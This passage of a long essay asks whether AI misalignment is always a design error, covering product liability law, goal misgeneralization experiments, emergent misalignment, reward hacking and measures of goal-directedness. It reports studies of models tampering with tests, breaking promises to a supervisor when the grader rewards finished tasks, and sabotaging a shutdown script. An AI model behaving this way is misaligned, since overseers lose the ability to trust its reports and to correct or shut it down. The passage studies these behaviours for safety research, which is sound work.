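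A fault that nobody could have discovered with current knowledge falls outside the narrow sense, so if any case of misalignment involves such a fault, the narrow claim is false. It is difficult to name one with confidence, because once somebody has found a fault, it tends to look as if they could have found it sooner. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests relied on information that hospitals would not have when they needed a prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such errors are hard to catch in complex models, but this one could be caught, so it isn't an example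 of an undiscoverable fault.

A better candidate would be a learned goal that affects behavior only in conditions no existing test reproduces, and that nobody can find by inspecting the network's weights. The appliance company's problem would be such a case if its engineers had tried every known test and inspection method and the system had passed them all.

A defender of the narrow claim can answer that releasing a system nobody can check is an avoidable mistake. Johnson said something similar about makers who can't predict what their programs will do. This may be right, but it places the mistake in the decision to release the system rather than in its design. Better engineers could not have removed the fault, so the company would have had to hold the system back until researchers found a way to detect such faults. Many people who consider misalignment a distinct risk want companies to do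 roughly that.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's "engineering problem"

Narayanan and Kapoor don't argue that a system's outputs are its developers' acts. They may seem to reduce misalignment to design error, because they regard AI as a tool and call deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". But when they call AI a tool, they mean that people can and should remain in control of it. They also give developers and deployers the primary responsibility for preventing accidents, but that duty doesn't make an accident their act, just as a hospital's duty to prevent infections doesn't make the infections acts of the hospital.

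In their account, a misaligned system works as designed, but a badly specified objective sets it against people's intent. This fits the boat-racing agent exactly. The appliance system that learned to seek thanks also acts against the company's intent, but it doesn't fit the rest of the account, because the company rewarded the right thing.

The gap was in the situations the system met during training, which left out polite customers, and a better objective would not have filled it. If staff had called those customers too, the system would not have been rewarded for a broken washing machine under the existing objective. If the system counts as working as designed because it does whatever its training led it to do, then no trained system could ever fail to work as designed. Narayanan and Kapoor's basic definition therefore covers a wrong learned goal, but their account of the cause needs to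 be wider. Shah and colleagues' account in terms of intrinsic reasons can include such a goal, because the reason for the harm lies in the system and its training whether or not the objective was right.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "engineering problem" in answer to people who think that a superintelligent AI could defeat every attempt to detect its deception. They say that developers already test for deception and can examine a system's internals, and that advances in AI also improve detection. These are reasons to think that people can solve the problem, but the narrow sense of design error requires that people already know how to solve it. Landing a rocket booster for reuse was an engineering problem for decades before anyone managed it, and the engineers who couldn't do it weren't making a mistake.

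Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations also fit poorly with the narrow claim. They do blame some design choices, especially the use of reinforcement learning to optimize a single objective over a long period, and they want research into designs less prone to specification gaming. But they place the primary defense against misalignment "downstream" of the model, in measures like better cybersecurity and stronger protection for critical infrastructure. If misalignment were always an avoidable design mistake, one would expect better design to be the primary defense. They do consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, but that judgment concerns its likelihood, not whether it is a design error.

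### Defects without fault in European law

Product liability law has long had to separate a defective product from a careless maker. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products, including software, that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the person has shown that it is likely, though the maker can rebut the presumption.

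The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) has special rules for products that keep learning after release. Courts must consider this ability when they decide whether a product is defective. A maker can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if it came from software that the maker still controls. The preamble confirms that such software includes machine-learning algorithms. It adds that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that the behavior causes. This puts the responsibility claim in legal form, and it could apply to a harmful learned goal even if the maker had chosen a good objective.

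The directive also includes a "development risk defence". A maker is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, at the time of release or while it controlled the product, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The preamble sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company's own ignorance is no defense. Member states may keep existing rules that hold companies liable even in these cases, and may adopt new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it.

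A maker can use this defense without denying that the product was defective, so in European law a product can have a defect that no competent maker could have known about. The legal idea of a defect is close to the wide sense of design error, and the defense covers much of what falls outside the narrow sense. The match isn't exact, because makers can sometimes discover a fault without knowing how to remove it. The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, chiefly injury, damage to property and loss of data. A customer who loses only money because of a false promise about a technician would have to rely on other law.

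Suppose a home robot injures someone. If the cause was a reversed sign in the code, the maker could not use the defense that the defect was undiscoverable at the time, because a competent check would have found it. The defense would also fail if the maker had rewarded the wrong thing and a trial run would have revealed this. If the robot had learned a wrong goal from a correct objective, the maker would escape liability only if no method available at the time could have exposed that goal, and only in countries that still allow the defense.

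American law is closer to the narrow sense. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American product liability began as a way to spare injured people from having to prove negligence, but it has drifted back toward negligence for design defects, and they must now show that a reasonable alternative design existed. This is difficult when an opaque algorithm played a part in causing the injury and nobody can identify a human error. The paper regards liability without proof of fault as a workable alternative for AI. Someone who holds the artifact view to keep companies responsible therefore has a practical reason not to insist that misalignment is always a mistake, because a company may owe nothing if the law requires a mistake and nobody can find one.

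## How could training give a system a goal that nobody specified?

A home robot that learns a wrong goal from a correct objective is the hardest case for anyone who thinks misalignment is always an avoidable mistake. Alignment researchers argue that this can happen even if training does nothing except raise the robot's score on that objective. They say the score on training examples only partly determines which goal the robot learns, and other features of the training process determine the rest.

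### Many policies with the same score

A *policy* is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. In a neural network the weights determine the policy, so a procedure that adjusts the weights is in effect searching among policies. It compares them only by how well they score in the finite set of situations that come up in training.

A simple system might face 1,000 situations and have to choose between two actions in each. Training covers 900 of them and always rewards the correct action. A policy that gets all 900 right earns a perfect score whatever it does in the other 100, so 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰, are tied. Only one of them is correct in all 1,000 situations, and it can't be identified from the training score because the score is the same for all of them.

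Training favors some of these policies over others. Networks tend to learn patterns that carry over to new situations, which is why they are useful, and often the pattern is the one the makers wanted. But the objective alone does not determine which pattern a network learns. The data also matter, because if two features always appear together in training, a policy that responds to either one earns the same score. The architecture, the way the units connect, makes some patterns easier to represent than others. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also favors some patterns, and the random weights at the start of training can affect which one the network learns. Researchers call the built-in tendencies *inductive biases*. People choose the architecture and the optimizer, but they rarely know which of two equally scored policies those choices will favor.

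The appliance company's second system had such a tie, between working appliances and thank-you messages. The network could read the thanks in the conversation but couldn't see the washing machine in the customer's kitchen. Training wouldn't necessarily lead it to pursue thanks instead of working appliances, but thanks may well be the easier feature to learn.

### The idea of a learned objective

People have publicly discussed this possibility since at least 2016. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the first systematic account in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They distinguish a system's purpose, which is what somebody optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap has a purpose, because a person designed it to keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal.

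Hubinger and colleagues count a network as having a goal only if it is an *optimizer*, meaning that it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by some objective represented inside it. They call this internal objective the *mesa-objective*, and the objective that programmers use in training the *base objective*. Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever the training procedure happened to find that produced good scores on the base objective.

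"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an agent that learns to find doors in mazes, where every door in training is red. Its base objective gives 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An objective that gives 1 point for reaching something red would produce the same scores throughout training. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might go to a door or to a red object, and we can't tell which from its training scores.

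Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to evolution, though only as an evocative analogy that they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny. Natural selection favors organisms that pass on their genes, but it produced humans, who tend to care about other things and sometimes decide not to have children. One obvious difference between the two is that engineers can look at a bad result and change the training.

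Later researchers dropped the requirement of an internal search, because it is hard to verify and the problem can arise without it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) defines the problem by how a system behaves in a new setting. The system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to perform the task well, but its behavior must fit some other goal instead of the intended one.

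Their agent that followed a partner around colored spheres shows the difference between losing a capability and having the wrong goal. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map because its skill had failed. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it moved around obstacles as skillfully as before and followed the partner from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe the penalties. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so this agent's competence made its result worse.

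### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best-known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the goal as correctly specified, because collecting the coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any reward.

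The researchers trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. Then the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same points in training as getting the coin.

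Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and a larger share reduced it further. They also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. Even the agent trained without randomly placed coins reached the coin somewhat more often than that, so it had not learned to ignore the coin completely.

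The agent could have learned to go to the end wall rather than to go right, since either goal would explain its behavior. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. The network also had a part called the critic, which estimates how many points lie ahead. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part that chose the agent's actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

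In another of their games, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red line instead, it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. It is unclear which choice would have been correct, because the training did not establish whether color or shape mattered.

These are small networks playing simple games, and later work corrected the agent's behavior in CoinRun. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right learned to pursue the coin after further training on new levels, without any information about reward there. But the pattern also appeared in a language model. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknown quantities that the model had to ask about. When they then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied, "What's 6?"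 Every example had included a question before the answer, and Gopher still asked one when it had nothing to find out.

A defender of the artifact view can fairly say that competent engineers would have moved the coin around, since doing so in 2 percent of the levels would have made a large difference. But they would have needed to know in advance what to vary, as with the appliance company's polite customers, and the maker of a general-purpose language model has far more possibilities to consider.

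### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples can also behave badly on largely unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. The examples explain why the model learned to behave badly, but nobody specified how far that behavior would spread.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the spread was broad but uneven, and looked for its causes. They varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for a model that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They also recorded the model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training, and could use it to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Finally, they found that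 the training shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. These results suggest that the spread depends heavily on what the model had already learned.

A model learns much of what it knows in pre-training, from text that other people wrote for other reasons. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) presents evidence that pre-training text about AI affects how well aligned the resulting model is. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. Developers choose to collect this text, but they have usually not decided what it should teach a model about how AI systems behave.

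Reward hacking can have a similar spreading effect. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat in the kind of training companies use also became misaligned in unrelated situations. After ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, which required it to act over many steps. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating.

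Their most revealing remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which developers describe reward hacking during training as acceptable behavior. The model still learned to cheat, but the misalignment did not spread to other situations. Later research found that inoculation can still leave undesirable effects. Even so, if the actions that training rewards fully determine what a model learns, it is hard to explain why the description changed how the model behaved elsewhere.

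*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four simulated games with deliberate loopholes, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance for the model to grade itself. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to. This is specification gaming. Unlike in CoinRun, the objective was at fault because it rewarded cheating, and a better objective would have prevented this. But specification gaming can occur together with the kind of fault seen in CoinRun, and then closing the loophole may not undo what the model learned from it.

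### Models that side with their grader

A model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning might learn the very general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and doing that. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs. As long as it rewards what the developers want, a model with this strategy behaves exactly like one that does what the developers want. To tell the two models apart, somebody has to test them in cases where what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want.

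In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks and measured how far each copy's style followed the grader's preferences. They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified that party in most tests.

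They applied it to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they made 36 variants, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the difference between following one and following the other stayed flat or changed comparatively little. So the later models had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

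In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded finished tasks.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
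|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents had not taught it to lie. When the leadership demanded honesty, that rate barely changed, but documents in which the grader rewarded honesty cut it to 9 percent. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the model's written reasoning refers to the leadership's rule, discusses how the grader would mark the task, and ends with a decision to make the promise and then use the tool.

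The same method detected the effect of reward hacking. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents had never mentioned tampering with tests, which suggests that the training had taught the models something broader than a particular trick.

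Højmark and colleagues studied how this tendency grew in a single training run of one model family, mostly with short programming tasks. They also acknowledge that training on the documents may have changed the models in ways they did not check. The o3 model that OpenAI released after safety training may not act the same way, but the results show that training for capabilities can produce a model whose honesty depends on what the grader rewards.

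Developers never asked for that dependence, and the remedy that worked for CoinRun may not remove it. When the coin is placed randomly, an agent that always goes right loses points, so training discourages going right. A model that correctly predicts its grader loses no points, however varied the training environments are, so training has nothing to correct.

### How an unrewarded trait can spread

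A little arithmetic shows how training can strengthen a trait that the reward does not measure. Suppose 40 percent of a model's replies are correct and confident, 10 percent are correct and hesitant, 20 percent are wrong and confident, and 30 percent are wrong and hesitant. That makes 60 percent confident. If a round of training doubles the weight of correct replies relative to wrong ones, the confident share becomes

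(0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.0 / 1.5 ≈ 67 percent.

The reward depended only on correctness, but confidence rose because it was more common among correct replies. The general rule comes from evolutionary biology, where it is known as the Price equation. In its simplest form,

Δ*s̄* = Cov(*w*, *s*) / *w̄*,

where *s* is the level of the trait, *w* is the weight that selection gives to each case, and a bar marks an average. In the example the covariance is 0.1 and the average weight is 1.5, which gives the same rise of about 7 percentage points.

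*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to reinforcement learning. In a simple simulation, the researchers kept the reward function fixed and varied only how strongly a trait correlated with good actions. The trait became more common when its correlation with reward was positive and rarer when it was negative. Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test explanations they have mostly argued about in words.

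More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* bases this hypothesis on a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. If this holds for real systems, making training more varied to correct one wrong goal may encourage another.

### Grown or engineered

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that modern AI is "grown, not crafted". They argue that engineers understand the training process but not the billions of weights it produces, so a model can end up with drives that nobody chose and nobody can find by reading those weights.

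In the 2026 talk, Bryson replies directly to this way of speaking by claiming that deep learning is "also engineered", though without discussing the book. Bryson recounts a series of human inventions. In the 1980s, backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error, made it possible to train networks with several layers. Engineers later found ways to start the layers learning, let them specialize and then lock in the result. Bryson concludes that systems engineering is obligatory for AI, as for every other artifact.

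Bryson is talking about the process, and Yudkowsky and Soares about its result, so both can be right. Beer is a manufactured product even though yeast does the fermenting, because a brewer chooses the yeast, the sugar and the temperature. Calling AI "grown" is misleading if it suggests that developers can only watch, since moving a few coins changed what the CoinRun agent learned, and describing cheating as acceptable changed how far misalignment spread. But nobody at OpenAI set out to make a model whose honesty depended on its grader, so calling AI "engineered" is also misleading if it suggests that developers selected the outcome.

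So the argument about growth shows that people can engineer every part of a process without specifying the goal that comes out of it. Its wording suggests a broader conclusion, but it doesn't show that training is outside human control or that makers are less responsible for what they release.

### What "goal" has to mean

The argument only works if "goal" means more than an outcome that fits a system's behavior. Hubinger and colleagues point out that in this weaker sense even a bottle cap has an objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. That description is true but useless, because we can't use it to predict anything we didn't already know.

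Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter test. They compare two explanations of a system's path, which they call τ. One treats the system as an *agent* that pursues some reward *R*, and the other as a *device* that follows some fixed rule *d*. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over the possible rewards or rules:

*p*ₐ(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)  and  *p*_d(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*),

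where η is how plausible each reward or rule was to begin with. The system counts as goal-directed if *p*ₐ is larger on average. If it is also earning little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralized.

They tried this test on sample paths in a small grid. One set of paths always led to the target's old location, whatever the starting point, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that these came from an agent. Another set followed a memorized route and wandered at random away from it, and for these the probability was about 0.07. The test can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a broken habit without any assumption about what the system experiences. But it is impractical for a large model, because nobody can list all the goals such a model might have or say how plausible each one is.

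Some researchers also want evidence from inside the network. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses *internally represented goals*, which include any learned representation that plays the role of a reward when the system selects actions. Such evidence would help distinguish goals that fit the same behavior, as "go right" and "go to the wall" did before the researchers changed the wall. Some of this evidence is beginning to appear. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found a representation of the grader inside its model Claude Fable 5, and that the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training when researchers pushed the network's activity away from that representation. Qureshi, summarizing Owain Evans's research, describes a similar "internal dial" for traits such as sycophancy, but cautions that it does not explain the model's full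 conception of a complex idea.

Others doubt that "goal" is the right unit for describing these systems. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing language models through smaller computations that influence action in particular contexts, such as one that makes a robot grab whatever it classifies as trash. A robot might contain many such patterns without anything that corresponds to "keep the floor clean". Attributing a goal to it would then summarize the patterns, and the summary would fail wherever they stopped working together. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' efforts to score well by unintended means as "still somewhat incoherent", so how consistent such behavior is remains an open question.

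The claim that training can produce a goal nobody specified requires only a functional sense of "goal", because we can test whether a functional description predicts which outcome the system will reach in new circumstances. The larger claim that such a system would seek power also requires the goal to persist in conditions far from any that researchers have tested.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that evaluates those results. Improving poor predictions makes the system more reliable, but if the evaluations are wrong, better predictions can do harm because the system then plans more competently for the wrong result.

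## Do AI failures look like pursuit of a wrong goal or like malfunction?

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, while one that is merely unreliable should fail in different ways and sometimes succeed. Researchers can look for this difference by giving a language model the same task many times, because the model picks its words partly at random and its answers can vary.

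### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement, using a standard piece of statistics that splits a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer over many runs. Variance is how widely the separate answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

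error-incoherence = variance / error.

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes on every run, and a score of 1 means none of its error is consistent across runs.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions many times. Model A always gets the same two questions wrong and the other eight right. Model B has a 20 percent chance of getting any given question wrong on each try. Both are wrong 20 percent of the time, so they would get the same score on a test that reports only accuracy.

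We can compare the two models by scoring a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0, so the ideal score is always 0. Model A's average score is 1 on each of the two questions it gets wrong, so its bias² on those questions is 1 and its variance is 0. Its bias² averages 0.2 over all ten questions. Model B's average score on every question is 0.2, so its bias² is 0.2² = 0.04. Its score is 0.2 away from that average 80 percent of the time and 0.8 away the rest of the time, so its variance is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

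| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8 |

Hägele and colleagues scored coding tasks this way, checking whether the model's code passed each test in a set. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

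### Longer reasoning and larger models

The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software. Other questions covered safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objective. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. Nearly every estimate used at least 30 runs per question.

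The clearest result was that the more reasoning a model wrote before answering, or the more actions it took while coding, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Hard questions tend to get longer reasoning, so difficulty alone could have produced this result. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar. This is good evidence, but the way the questions are built could also explain it. If a wrong option is plausible only after a long argument, long runs will spread over more options whichever model answers.

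The effect of model size on incoherence depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The networks seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

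Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* quotes an example from a blog post about the research, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The idea goes back to Sohl-Dickstein (2023), later one of Hägele's co-authors, who pointed out that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet and are still "a hot mess" of inconsistent behavior. If the prediction is right, it favors the artifact view, because engineers already have methods for dealing with unreliable machines.

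### Problems with the ratio

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If a model has the same chance *p* of being wrong on every question, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and its error is *p*, so its error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. If engineers improve Model B until it is wrong only 1 percent of the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0.8 to 0.99, even though it changes its answer much less often.

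*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is worse in the KL version of the measure, which was used for the multiple-choice results on model size. They invented answer patterns and scored them with Hägele and colleagues' own code. A model that gave the right answer eight times out of nine scored 1.000 for incoherence, one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125, and one that divided its answers evenly among three options scored 0.940. The measure therefore rated the model that was nearly always right as the most incoherent of the three. Model B would also score about 1.

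Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of incoherence to the original data, including how often two runs on the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three model families. This greatly weakens the claim that incoherence grows with size. It weakens the result about long reasoning less, because the longer and shorter runs were about equally accurate.

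RobertM, whose critique quotes the blog post, objected that the ratio has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model could have a tiny error that is almost all variance, and so count as highly incoherent, while competently pursuing goals that conflict with ours. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time. Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and changed it to "error-incoherence".

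Sohl-Dickstein's reply assumes that researchers have measured the right errors, but bias is always relative to a target that somebody chose. In the appliance example, the support agent sends a polite message and closes the ticket every time. It makes no errors if the target is a closed ticket, but its error is all bias if the target is a solved problem. Hägele and colleagues think their tasks had no serious mismatch of this kind. Where there is one, they worry that it will come to dominate the error as models improve, so they want more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how often specification gaming will occur.

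A model can also err consistently without having a wrong goal. Model A may never have learned the facts it needed for two of the questions. RobertM similarly points out that the smallest networks in the optimizer experiment went wrong because they lacked the ability to do better.

The ratio can miss a learned goal when the goal's effects depend on circumstances. In Højmark and colleagues' honesty test, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87 or 9 percent of the time, depending on what its grader rewarded. If we treat the test as a single question with honesty as the target, the error-incoherence is 0.13 in the first condition and 0.91 in the second. The model's errors therefore look systematic in the first condition and mostly random in the second, yet doing what the grader rewards explains both results. Error-incoherence misses this explanation because it compares runs within one condition,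 not across the two.

### Contradictions in newer models

Graham and colleagues also designed a test for more recent models. They note that a perfectly consistent system may give varying answers because a question is ambiguous or the system has no preference. In one earlier experiment, for example, models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a series of problems, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers found that the behavior largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

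To avoid such cases, they wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Individual models gave only one position on 71 to 94 percent of the questions.

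This doesn't show that these models are coherent in general, since Graham and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which a contradiction would be hard to excuse. They also switched off reasoning in most of the models that could reason and kept it low in the others, so the test doesn't show whether newer models still become less consistent when they reason for longer.

Models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples did much worse. One of them, trained to write insecure code, is a standard example of emergent misalignment. When Graham and colleagues asked whether it had goals its developers hadn't intended, it claimed in one answer that it strove for "maximum power and influence" and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place. Earlier researchers had trained a different model on harmless-looking facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, and reported that it took on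 Hitler's persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was as likely to bring up Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about its own identity.

These answers look more like the result of damage than of a hidden goal. The model trained on insecure code also lost 16 percentage points on a school mathematics test, though some of the other inconsistent models lost none. When Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary examples into the training data of two models with politically slanted economics answers, the models' consistency returned to normal. Emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence that the models pursue a particular goal.

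### Measuring goal-directedness

A more direct approach is to propose a goal and see how well it predicts what the system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a formal measure of this kind. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and it moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. Someone who knows nothing about the mouse would give each direction a probability of ½. Someone who thinks it wants cheese, but is imperfect at getting it, can give the right direction a probability of 0.8. The measure is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability assigned to what the mouse actually does:

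(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because the measure doesn't distinguish seeking from avoiding. A mouse that moved at random would score 0.

The mouse that succeeds 80 percent of the time has the same error rate as Model B and, if reaching the cheese is the target, the same error-incoherence of 0.8. Yet the mouse is clearly pursuing the cheese. So a system can pursue a goal, good or bad, even when a high share of its error is random.

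Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how much of its ability a model uses for a goal that someone has given it. They define this as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 centimeters, the model's skill at measuring blocks would allow 18, and it builds a tower of 17. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. Because the score is relative to what the model's skill allows, poor measurement isn't mistaken for lack of effort.

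Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, using tasks with three to five simulated blocks. Most models did not use their full abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

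These experiments covered only goals stated in the prompt, so they can't reveal a goal that training has added. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes a little closer to doing that. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to find its way through mazes drawn in text, and it did as well in rotated or mirrored mazes as in the originals. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were toward the key. The cause could be a weak learned attraction to keys or simple distraction. Behavior alone can't distinguish the two, so the researchers also examined the network's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the model's position and the exit, and found its moves broadly consistent with that map.

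Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it might or might not still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. The answer depends on which goals the observer chose to compare, so in their view a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They are right that no experiment picks out one true description of a goal, but researchers often don't need one. An experiment can decide between "wants cheese" and "wants food" if the two predict different movements when someone puts down a carrot. If they predict the same movements in every situation, the choice between them makes no difference to safety.

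### Blackmail tests and the lesson of ape language

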